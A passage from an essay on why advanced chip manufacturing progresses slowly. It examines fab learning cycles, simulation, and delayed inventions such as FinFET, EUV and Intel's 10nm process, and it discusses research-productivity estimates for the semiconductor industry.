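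Engineers can inspect some of these structures along the way, but they cannot measure how a transistor switches until it has electrical contacts. They cannot test a complete memory or processor until the wiring above it is finished, which may be hundreds of steps later. The factory keeps starting new wafers in the meantime, so if a run takes four months and a fault near the beginning shows up only at the end, four months' worth of wafers may have it.

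Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, is trying to manufacture 2-nanometre chips with process technology that IBM developed. In July 2025 it announced that its first transistors worked. By November 2026 it still had no working SRAM, the fast memory circuits inside processors, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Rapidus was supposed to demonstrate this memory by the summer.

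A 256-megabit SRAM of the kind TSMC uses for tests has about 1.6 billion transistors, six per cell. If one transistor in a million were faulty, a test of a few thousand individual transistors would probably find nothing wrong, but the memory would contain about 1,600 faults. Without spare cells, a 90% yield would require no more than about one fatal fault per 15 billion transistors. Memory is also sensitive to small differences between transistors, because those in each cell have to be closely matched for the cell to store data reliably.

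Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and its report does not specify whether single cells or only larger arrays are failing. Rapidus is also a new company with a new factory and is reportedly struggling with dust. According to 聯合新聞網's *Rapidus出師不利？*, a Taiwanese report based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, it still plans to start standard production between October 2027 and March 2028 but has delayed a high-performance version for AI until April 2028 or later. Whatever the exact fault, the case is good evidence that a company can have another company's recipe and still need years of work to use it.

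### The cycle of process development

Engineers develop a process by running wafers, measuring them, looking for the causes of failures, changing the recipe and running more wafers. The measurements include electrical tests and inspection of the wafer's surface. To find a cause, engineers may have to work out which part of a circuit failed, cut the chip open there and examine it under an electron microscope. What they find may suggest several explanations, which they then have to test on new wafers.

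According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development*, each cycle takes about two months to process the test wafers and another month to analyse them and change the recipe. Getting a process ready for production typically takes 8 to 12 of these cycles at $45 million to $50 million each, or two to three years and $360 million to $600 million in total. The article promotes simulation software, so it may overstate how slow and expensive physical trials are, and its figures date from the FinFET era. But they fit TSMC's more recent record quite well. Over half of TSMC's 2-nanometre test memories already worked in April 2023, and volume production started in late 2025, which left time for about ten three-month cycles.

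That period also overlapped with production of the previous generation, which had begun in 2022. TSMC works on several generations at once, so it can introduce a new one every two to three years even though each takes longer than that to develop.

A complete run for a 2-nanometre chip typically takes 120 days, according to Rapidus figures in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Rapidus has a reason to overstate the usual time because it wants to sell faster production, but its figure is within the Semiconductor Industry Association's range for advanced processes. Rapidus promises to cut the time to 50 days, and to 15 for urgent lots. Since it has reportedly yet to make a memory that works, nobody knows whether it can make good chips that quickly.

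Partial runs are much quicker, since engineers can stop once they have built the structure they want to test. Rapidus had its first transistor measurements 12 days after starting its first lot, according to Converge Digest. The table below shows how many trials fit in a year if each has to wait for the result of the one before. It allows a month to analyse a complete run and, as a guess, a week for a partial one. The last column shows how many would fit if analysis took no time.

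| Kind of trial | Days until results | Days of analysis | Trials a year | Trials a year with instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run at normal 2 nm speed | 120 | 30 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Complete run in a FinFET development programme | 60 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Complete run at Rapidus's promised speed | 50 | 30 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Urgent run at Rapidus's promised speed | 15 | 30 | 8 | 24 |
| Partial run to a transistor measurement | 12 | 7 | 19 | 30 |

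Faster analysis helps much more when the physical part of the cycle is short. Instant analysis would allow only a quarter more trials a year with normal 2-nanometre runs, but it would triple the number with 15-day runs.

A factory can start test lots every day without waiting for earlier ones to finish, so new results also arrive every day. But engineers chose the recipe behind each result weeks or months earlier, before they had results from the lots already in production.

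### Why a run takes so long

Factories usually measure their speed in days per mask layer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from before EUV lithography was in regular use, puts the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best at 0.8. It reports 40 to 50 layers for a 28-nanometre chip and 80 to 85 for a 7-nanometre one, so the time in the factory roughly doubled, from about 40 days to more than 80. Lithography machines sped up from 100 wafers an hour to 275 in the meantime, but the added steps more than offset the gain. An ASML executive expected EUV to save at least a month at 7 nanometres by replacing repeated printing steps, yet a typical 2-nanometre run still takes 120 days.

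Wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting in front of machines, as both Semiconductor Engineering and EmbeddedRelated explain. The average time a lot spends in the factory equals the number of lots inside divided by the number that start each month. A factory that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month therefore takes an average of three months to finish one. Grouping wafers into lots of 25 also adds waiting. Each wafer may need only a minute in the lithography machine, but it has to wait for the other 24, so the whole lot may spend 45 minutes there.

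Factories could cut this waiting by running fewer wafers, but then expensive machines would stand idle. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory with very little work can run at the speed of the processing itself. So a large part of the 120 days comes from an economic choice rather than a limit set by chemistry or physics. A company that cared enough about speed could get results sooner by keeping a development line half empty, though at great expense. This weakens the case that fabrication engineering has a fixed pace.

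How quickly engineers can analyse a wafer may matter more than how quickly they can make one. In *Faster learning cycles*, the industry analyst Hutcheson describes chipmakers that tried to save money by centralising or outsourcing their laboratories. Answers to technical questions had taken half a day to a day, and now took one to two weeks. In development work, when each question depends on the last answer, seven questions can take a fast company one week and a slow one 14. Hutcheson adds that people lose their train of thought while they wait, which lengthens the delay. He saw the slow companies fall behind after the 130-nanometre generation, and most had given up by 65 nanometres. He blames the slower answers rather than the rising cost of factories. However, companies short of money may have been more likely both to cut their laboratories and to drop out, so his account does not settle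 the cause.

### How thought can reduce the number of runs

These delays matter less if engineers need fewer runs, and simulation is the most obvious way to reduce the number. Virtual fabrication software builds a three-dimensional model of the structures that a recipe should produce. Semiconductor Engineering reports that engineers can create or change such a model in minutes or hours, and SEMI, an industry association, describes running the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months. A simulation can show that an etch will leave material in a gap, which engineers would otherwise need a two-month run to discover.

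But a simulation can reveal only problems that its model includes. Virtual fabrication uses simplified models of each step, often tuned by the companies that make the equipment. More fundamental physics simulations have been too slow for whole processes, and they are not always accurate. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* reports that a standard quantum-mechanical method does not accurately model how one iodine-containing coating responds to EUV light. According to *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026), the small number of photons also means that accurate EUV simulation takes a lot of computation and is inherently probabilistic.

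The randomness is a limited obstacle because an engineer choosing a recipe only needs to know how often contacts fail, not which ones will. But the predicted failure rate has to be right to within a few in ten billion, and a small error in the model could change it a lot. Engineers therefore have to check predictions on real wafers, although they need fewer wafers than they would without a model.

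Better measurement saves time by revealing faults earlier. If engineers detect a fault at step 200 of 1,000 instead of at the end, and the steps take equal time, they save 96 days of a 120-day run. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time throughout the early stages of manufacturing, where other factories process many in batches. Rapidus (2025) describes adjusting one wafer, inspecting it and then applying the change to the wafers that follow. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that advanced processes now take about a year after tape-out to reach a commercial yield, compared with three to six months for mature ones. It attributes this partly to batch processing, which gives engineers too few data points. Rapidus hopes to shorten the time to three to six months, but its early trouble with SRAM suggests this may be difficult.

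Engineers can also test many changes in parallel. In 1946 Robin Plackett and Peter Burman published an experimental design that can estimate the separate effects of 11 settings in 12 trials. A process engineer could run each of the 12 combinations on two wafers and fit the whole experiment into a single lot, which would take one run of 150 days. Changing one setting per run would take 11 runs, or about four and a half years.

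The plan works only if the settings do not strongly change one another's effects, and in chipmaking they often do. Some machines also process a whole batch of wafers at once, so engineers can't give each wafer a different setting. Natural variation can also hide the results. Intel had to fix a problem in which some 18A wafers yielded well and others poorly after going through the same process. Bohn (1995) cites earlier work showing that engineers who ignore measurement errors can draw the wrong conclusions from an experiment. More wafers help with both problems. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC credits production volume and product variety for much of the improvement in its defect densities, because they expose faults sooner.

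Finding the cause of a fault is slow partly because of how the work is done. Several teams usually share it, pass data to one another by hand and start from long lists of possible causes, many of them wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*, another article that promotes software, proposes ranking the possible causes automatically and having the laboratory investigate only the most likely ones. Better reasoning could help a great deal here, although somebody would still have to cut the chip open.

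As a rough calculation, ten cycles of three months take 30 months, but they would take 20 if analysis took no time. If engineers also needed only half as many cycles, the programme would take 10 months, a third of the original time. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, considers the same reduction to one-third credible for semiconductor development as a whole. His main example, however, is that teams now fix design problems in days instead of weeks, and design changes do not have to wait for a wafer until tape-out. Nobody has yet shown that process development can realistically be done in half as many cycles.

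Simulation and measurement improved a great deal between TSMC's 7-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations, so if they greatly reduced the number of runs, defects should have fallen faster with each generation. TSMC's chart, as Tom's Hardware describes it, does not show that pattern. Defects fell fastest early on at 5 nanometres, and the 2-nanometre curve closely matched the 3-nanometre one, although TSMC has since said that 2-nanometre yields improved faster, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Intel's chief financial officer said that on 14A, the successor to 18A, defects were falling in a way the company had not seen since its 22-nanometre process many years earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*), but Intel does not plan volume production until 2029. Each generation was harder to make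 than the last, and the 2-nanometre one introduced a new transistor, so better tools probably saved many runs, but the added difficulty offset most of the saving.

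## What delayed inventions and failed process generations show

Slow trials explain why factories could have held chips back, and the time ideas took to reach production is a rough test of whether they did. If good ideas were scarce, chipmakers would put each one into production soon after somebody thought of it, whereas ideas would have to wait until factories could use them if fabrication engineering were the limit.

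The table gives approximate dates for six well-known inventions. The last two are ways of printing finer patterns.

| Invention | First proposed | First working version | First volume use | Years from working version to volume use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar transistor | 1957 | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| FinFET | mid-1980s | 1989 | 2011 | 22 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | by 1990 | 1990 | 2022 | 32 |
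| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1984 | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Chemically amplified resist | about 1980 | early 1980s | mid-1980s | about 4 |
| Immersion lithography | 1980s | 2003 (full machine) | about 2006 | about 3 |

Three of the six inventions waited more than twenty years, but the dates don't show why. Engineers may have been struggling to make them, which would count against the view that ideas set the pace. Or they may have ignored the inventions because the older methods still worked.

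### The planar transistor

In the late 1950s the most advanced silicon transistors were mesa transistors, named after their flat-topped shape. A transistor depends on its junctions, the boundaries between regions of silicon that contain different impurities. In a mesa transistor the junctions were exposed at the surface, where a speck of dust could ruin them. On 1 December 1957 Jean Hoerni, a physicist who had co-founded Fairchild that September, sketched a flat transistor in his notebook, with a layer of silicon dioxide that would stay on the surface and protect the junctions.

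In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore recalled a wait of a "couple of years" before Fairchild could try Hoerni's transistor. He blamed the company's mask-making camera, which had only three lenses, while the transistor needed four matching masks. *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* (Riordan, 2007) gives dates that imply a shorter wait. Jay Last, another founder, improvised a fourth mask in February 1959, and Hoerni showed his colleagues a working transistor in March, 15 months after the notebook entry. Fairchild sold the first one in April 1960, so "a couple of years" fits the wait for a product better than the wait for a first try.

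If Last could improvise the mask, it was probably not the main obstacle in 1958. Fairchild had an order from IBM that year but no working transistor, so its founders concentrated on the simpler mesa design. It was also conventional wisdom, according to Moore (1998) in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology*, that the oxide was contaminated after processing and had to be removed.

The need changed around the end of 1958, when some of the mesa transistors that Fairchild had sold began to fail. A technician traced the fault to loose particles inside the cans, and workers began tapping each can with a pencil to see whether anything came loose. Meanwhile, in a quick experiment, a technician left the oxide over one junction of a mesa transistor and got much steadier results. The fourth mask followed soon afterwards.

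The 13 months between the prototype and the first sale, a little under half of the 28 months, went into fabrication engineering. According to Riordan, only a few planar transistors in every hundred worked at first. Moore explains that the new masking steps were far more sensitive to pinholes in the oxide, and that engineers had to remove particles from the light-sensitive coating and dust from the factory before yields matched those of the mesa transistor. Most of the remaining 15 months went to other priorities and a mistaken belief, and better judgement could have shortened that part of the delay.

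### Transistors in three dimensions

Hitachi researchers built the first FinFET-like transistor in 1989, according to IEEE, the engineers' association. O'Reagan and Fleming (2018), in *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, trace it to a "trench transistor" that Texas Instruments studied in the mid-1980s. In 1997 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, about a tenth of the size then in production. Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, sketched his proposal on a flight to Japan. The inventor of the Hitachi device soon joined Hu's team, which had working FinFETs by the end of the decade.

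Rhodes (2011), in *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*, reports that in 2000 the Berkeley researchers estimated that volume production of the FinFET was about ten years away. Their estimate was close, as Intel announced the first production version in May 2011 (Intel, 2011).

Hu says chipmakers waited a decade because the old transistor "was not broken yet" (quoted in IEEE, 2020). They were still improving flat transistors by straining the silicon and changing the gate materials. O'Reagan and Fleming likewise found that Intel switched once it had largely exhausted the existing methods. Even then, some competitors thought Intel was taking a multibillion-dollar gamble.

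But engineers also had fabrication problems to solve during those years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* explains that a fin's width must be only a third to a half of the gate's length, which was too thin to print directly. Engineers learned to print a wider line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the line, leaving two narrow walls that served as the pattern for two fins. They also had to grow extra silicon at the ends of the fins to reduce electrical resistance. Intel's first fins were 8 nanometres wide and 34 nanometres tall.

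The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody knows whether Intel could have introduced the FinFET in 2006 if it had needed to. The Berkeley team's accurate forecast doesn't help much, because the team may have correctly judged how long the engineering would take, or only when flat transistors would stop shrinking.

The gate-all-around transistor took even longer to reach factories, and its design changed along the way. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) traces it to 1990, when researchers first surrounded a silicon channel with a gate. By 2003 researchers had narrowed the channel to a thin wire, which leaks little current when the transistor is off but also carries little when it is on. Samsung engineers stacked several wires in 2004 to carry more current, though each added wire slowed the switching. In 2006 a French team that included Ernst replaced the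 wires with wide, thin sheets, and in 2017 IBM showed that stacked sheets could offer a wider path for current than a FinFET of the same area. Samsung began initial production in June 2022 (Samsung, 2022), and TSMC followed with volume production in 2025. Production therefore began 32 years after the first gate-all-around transistor, but only 16 years after the first version with sheets, the design that factories adopted.

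Factories also needed other inventions before they could build the sheets. French engineers had etched out silicon-germanium in this way in experimental transistors around 1999. But filling the gaps required atomic layer deposition, which entered chip manufacturing only in the 2000s. This technique builds up a material one layer of atoms at a time, even on the underside of a sheet.

Berkeley Lab researchers had already made such transistors another way in 2006, when standard methods struggled with the shape. They grew upright silicon wires chemically and surrounded them with gates (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The devices performed about as well as ordinary transistors of the day. The industry nevertheless waited until it could make the shape by its usual methods of depositing and etching layers, and FinFETs worked well in the meantime.

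### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

In 1984, Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began to consider printing chips with what is now called extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. He presented his first images two years later, and the audience doubted that they were real. Their resolution was 4 micrometres (*EUV Lithography*), several times coarser than the features of chips then in production. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) quotes American reviewers of a 1986 Bell Laboratories proposal as saying that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. Factories were printing features that small by the early 2000s.

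In 1990 AT&T used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print features of 50 nanometres, which showed that the basic method worked. It took another 29 years for a chip made this way to go on sale. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so engineers had to put the whole optical path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Many ordinary materials release gas in a vacuum, so the engineers also had to build the machine from different materials.

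EUV's worst problem was the light source. The solution, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, was a laser that hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Early sources were too dim to expose wafers quickly enough, and ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 an hour. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once expected volume production in 2006 and admitted in 2019 that his estimate had been 13 years too early.

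Money explains part of the delay. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, and an Intel-led group then provided $250 million. ASML assigned only a small team when it set out to build a prototype in 2001. In 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion in return for shares, and commercial products followed in 2019.

Demand for EUV also weakened at a critical time. The industry's roadmap had called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, but engineers found ways to keep using the older deep-ultraviolet machines, which VerWey reports made EUV less urgent. Those methods required several exposures in place of one. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep-ultraviolet light and nine with EUV.

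Even so, EUV is better evidence than the FinFET that something other than ideas limited progress. By the mid-2000s the industry wanted an EUV machine, and several companies were trying to build one. Canon gave up first, then Nikon in 2011. ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 but spent years raising its output, and chipmakers needed one or two process generations to learn how to use it.

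Those years involved a lot of invention, but most of it happened through experiments. By the earlier definition, months of experiments count as fabrication engineering even when they end in a new idea. Not all of these experiments were slow ones that needed a finished wafer. Engineers can measure the power of a light source as soon as they switch it on, so the delay there probably came more from the difficulty of the problem and the number of failed attempts than from the length of each attempt.

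Experts also could not tell in advance which technology would win. SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, convened a task force in 1997 that ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM and NTT abandoned X-rays when the masks proved unworkable. Nikon worked on electron beams until 2005 and stopped because the beams could not print wafers fast enough. Companies had many proposals but had to spend years building machines to find out which were practical.

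### Two ideas that spread quickly

Some ideas reach factories within a few years, particularly when they remove an obstacle without requiring much new equipment. Around 1980 IBM wanted to print with deep-ultraviolet light, but its mercury lamps emitted very little of it. The usual light-sensitive coatings (resists) would have needed impractically long exposures, because each photon changed at most about one molecule. Hiroshi Ito, Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet devised a resist in which light releases an acid. When the wafer is baked, each acid molecule sets off hundreds of reactions, so the resist needs little light.

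This chemically amplified resist let IBM get more out of the kind of exposure machine it already had. By the mid-1980s IBM was using the resist to make one-megabit memory chips. It had invented the resist, owned the factory and needed the chips, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to use it. Most other chipmakers had no use for the resist until the 1990s, when they moved to deep-ultraviolet lasers. Factories also had to filter their air, because traces of chemicals in it neutralised the acid and spoiled the patterns.

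Immersion lithography was an even simpler idea. The machine keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Light of 193 nanometres has a shorter wavelength in water, by a factor of 1.44:

193 / 1.44 = 134 nanometres

In the early 2000s equipment makers struggled to develop machines that used light of 157 nanometres, which needed lenses made from a crystal that was hard to produce. Putting water between the lens and the wafer gave a shorter effective wavelength with lasers that factories already had. Burn Lin of TSMC argued for this method in 2002, ASML printed its first images with a prototype in 2003, and machines for volume production arrived around 2006. Engineers still had to keep bubbles out of the water and stop stray drops from marking the wafer, but that took only a few years.

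Yet the idea was old. Microscopists have put liquid between lens and specimen since the nineteenth century, and researchers proposed doing the same for chips in the 1980s. Chipmakers adopted immersion about twenty years after those proposals and about four years after Lin's campaign began. For most of the time between the proposals and the campaign, they had easier ways to print finer lines. Immersion also helped keep deep-ultraviolet machines useful, which is one reason EUV could arrive so late.

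### Intel's 10-nanometre process

The clearest failures to manufacture known ideas come from companies that urgently wanted to succeed and still missed their dates. Intel, which had led the industry with the FinFET, expected to make 10-nanometre chips in volume around 2016. It postponed them to 2017, shipped a small number in 2018 and reached volume only in 2019. TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which packed transistors about as densely as Intel's 10-nanometre process despite its name, had entered volume production in 2018.

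Intel had plenty of ideas. The title of its 2017 paper on the process, as listed by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, includes three of the process's new features. One is quadruple patterning, which applies the thin-wall trick twice to turn one printed line into four. Another places electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, where they take up less room. The third uses cobalt for some of the smallest wires. Intel chose these features partly because it wanted 2.7 times the density of its previous generation and had to reach it without EUV.

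Intel then took years to make them all work together at a good yield. Introducing several features at once is risky because one late feature holds up the rest. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be ready would be only 51%.

TSMC faced the same physics with the same kind of lithography but was more cautious. Its finest wires were 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre, which it could print with double patterning. Intel chose 36 nanometres, which required quadruple patterning. The delay was therefore a failure of fabrication engineering that began with Intel's choice of density target, which its managers later blamed. Better reasoning in about 2014 might have led them to choose an easier target, but the difficulty was much less obvious then than it is now, and once Intel had chosen, it had no quick way to fix the problem.

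### China's lithography programme

Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines from ASML, so China's government has organised a programme to copy them. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation based on accounts from people familiar with the work. Engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, completed a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

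The programme was still far from production in late 2026. A Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing a machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. Another report the same month described a light source shown at a Shanghai trade fair. Its maker, a start-up founded in 2024 and called either Landau Flint or Langdao Silex in English, claims that the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours. Staff at the fair said volume production was three to five years away (*Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026)).

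The start-up Langdao Silex claims to have a 15-watt EUV source. If throughput rises in proportion to power, that would be enough for about eight wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's 250-watt source. This estimate is probably too high, because Tom's Hardware observed that the start-up seems to have measured the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected it (reported in The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*).

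China is further along with immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. Immersion machines first went into volume production elsewhere about twenty years earlier.

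Researchers published the principles of EUV lithography for decades, and the Shenzhen team also had second-hand ASML parts to take apart and people who had worked on ASML's machines. This seems to have shortened the early stages a great deal. Kinoshita's idea took 22 years to become an ASML prototype, while the Shenzhen team built a prototype within what Jacobs describes as a six-year initiative.

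China's later stages don't look any faster than ASML's. One of ASML's 2006 prototypes printed complete test chips in 2008, two years after delivery, while the Chinese dates leave three to five years between the prototype and working chips. The comparison is loose, because "working" may mean more than ASML's test chips had to do. But it fits what one would expect if knowledge of the design is easy to transfer and the skill of building the machine is not. China's mirrors, for example, still lag behind those of ASML's supplier Zeiss, which take months to make and align.

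A normal competitor would face fewer obstacles than China does. According to VerWey, ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and buys the rest from a network of about 5,000 suppliers. The export controls that keep China from buying the machine also force it to replace much of that network. Part of China's delay therefore comes from politics and the loss of trade.

Huawei is also trying to solve the problem through chip design. It has begun selling phones with a chip that uses a technique it calls Logic Folding to shorten signal paths and increase density. The company's target is to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. If it does so with older lithography, ideas will have replaced some of the missing fabrication capability.

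### How much the delays prove

The main concepts behind the transistors and lithography of the 2010s and 2020s were in print by the early 1990s. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the ideas account, in which progress waits for someone to think of the next big concept. But the delay was not necessarily all due to fabrication problems. Much of it was harmless because the older method had not reached its limits, which favours the view that companies timed their investments to what they needed.

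Some inventions also depended on later inventions. Moore notes that Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a field-effect transistor, the ancestor of the type in nearly every chip today, in 1926. Bell Labs researchers presented a working silicon version in 1960, after they had learned to grow an oxide layer that left far fewer electron traps at the silicon surface. Making the device work required new knowledge about surfaces, which higher factory yields could not have replaced, so the 34-year delay supports the ideas account at least as much as the fabrication account.

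The cases are also a skewed sample, because people mostly write histories of inventions that succeeded after a struggle. Fewer histories cover small improvements that went into production within months, or proposals like X-ray lithography that failed after years of work. Including the quick successes would make fabrication look less important and including the failures would make it look more important, but nobody has collected a fair sample of both.

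A long wait also doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. If every idea takes twenty years to reach production but a new idea arrives every two years, one still reaches production every two years. Progress slows when an invention isn't ready by the time the old method reaches its limits. The FinFET was ready in time, but EUV was late, and engineers made up for the delay with extra exposures at extra cost. Intel's 10-nanometre process was late with nothing to replace it, and Intel lost its lead. The industry as a whole still advanced because TSMC did not have the same trouble.

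That leaves a smaller set of cases in which companies had the concept, the money and an urgent need, but still had to wait: the planar transistor's 13 months of yield work, EUV from the mid-2000s, Intel's three lost years and China's present efforts. These cases are good evidence that fabrication engineering can be the limit. In each, the companies still needed many small solutions, some of which would have been hard to find by thought alone. In 1958, Moore was looking for one metal that could connect to both kinds of silicon in a transistor. Everyone at Fairchild believed aluminium would fail on one of them. Robert Noyce suggested that he try it anyway, and it worked almost perfectly, though they didn't understand why until several years later.

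## What research effort, experience and money explain

Case histories can show that a company had to wait for a working fabrication process, but not what drove progress across the industry. Economists have tried to identify the cause by comparing how much chipmakers spent on research with how fast chips improved. Others have credited production experience, the money available for factories, or an industry-wide timetable.

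### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) asked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by research effort. If a technology improves by 10% a year with 100 researchers and later needs 200 to improve at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

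Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips by the number of transistors on a processor, which had doubled about every two years since 1971. They call this density, although some of the increase came from larger chips. Doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. They assumed this rate stayed constant until 2014 instead of measuring how it varied.

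"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. It divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of such people the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the number of transistors per chip did not grow any faster, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year.

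### How productivity can fall while returns stay high

The returns to research were very high, so the 18-fold fall does not mean that the industry was running out of ideas. These returns, written r, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Between 1971 and 2014, effort doubled about 4.2 times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

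Bloom and colleagues use a simple model that gives the same answer:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is the research effort in a given year, and α is a constant. β measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. For growth to stay constant, S has to rise just fast enough to make up for the fall in A^(−β), so it must grow β times as fast as A. This gives

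β = 0.068 / 0.35 ≈ 0.19

r = 1 / β = 0.35 / 0.068 ≈ 5

When yearly effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles just as often, so r is the same for both.

With this value of β, each doubling of the transistor count makes the next one about 14% harder. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 because the industry achieved 21.5 doublings and these small increases compounded. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, so each doubling of the economy's productivity makes the next more than ten times as hard. They suggest that chip research grew so quickly because demand for better chips was growing quickly too, which made companies willing to pay for more research even as its productivity fell.

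The figures depend on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so a large part of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of counting research, using patents to estimate how much of a firm's research concerned semiconductors. The last column below shows 35% divided by the yearly fall in research productivity.

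| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
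| Intel's semiconductor research only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The figure for Intel alone is misleading. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's estimated research, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects its own growth from almost nothing. The other estimates of r range from about 4.6 to 7.3.

### What the economists count as ideas

Much of the research behind these returns is fabrication engineering, so the returns do not show that ideas, in the sense of things people can write down and copy, set the pace. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, and research as whatever companies put in their research budgets. Those budgets pay for test wafers, machines and the engineers who track down defects, as well as for new designs. More than a quarter of the firms in their study make equipment.

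Dividing total research spending by a salary treats all of it as pay for researchers, which hides how much went on other things. Nintil, a blog that reanalysed the data, gives the 2015 salary as just under $93,000. One cycle of process development can cost $50 million. At that salary, it would count as about 540 researchers working for a year, even if most of the money went on running wafers.

The blog Nintil also came close to separating fabrication from design by counting only equipment makers and TSMC, which makes chips that other firms design. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after the adjustment for salaries. Effort therefore doubled three times, while transistor counts would have doubled ten times at a rate of once every two years, so r would be about 3.3. This r is probably too low, because TSMC was only eight years old in 1995 and its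 rapid growth afterwards exaggerates the growth in effort. Fabrication needed more and more research, but nobody has produced a comparable figure for design.

Even a clean split would not show how long the work has to take. The estimate of r comes from 43 years in which effort grew by about 7% a year, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if effort suddenly grew tenfold. Bloom and colleagues note that if research doubled in one year, some of the extra researchers might duplicate one another's work or be less talented.

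### Objections to the measurements

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. He was responding to a draft that estimated a 25-fold rise in research effort. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips 32 million times as dense. He did not find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling.

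Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that measured research productivity depends heavily on how an idea is defined. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They had chosen to study exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. This disagreement does not affect r, which compares doublings with doublings and so needs no unit for ideas. DeLong's description and the claim that ideas are getting harder to find describe the same numbers in different ways.

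Guzey and colleagues also question the rise in effort, and list four adjustments that together would more than cancel it:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, as in Bloom and colleagues' own lowest estimate.
- Leaving out semiconductor work on other products, such as solar cells and sensors, might halve it to 4-fold.
- If the most talented people moved to software, the average chip researcher might produce a quarter as many ideas, which would leave no increase.
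- If ageing, bureaucratic firms made their researchers half as productive, the effort needed would actually have halved.

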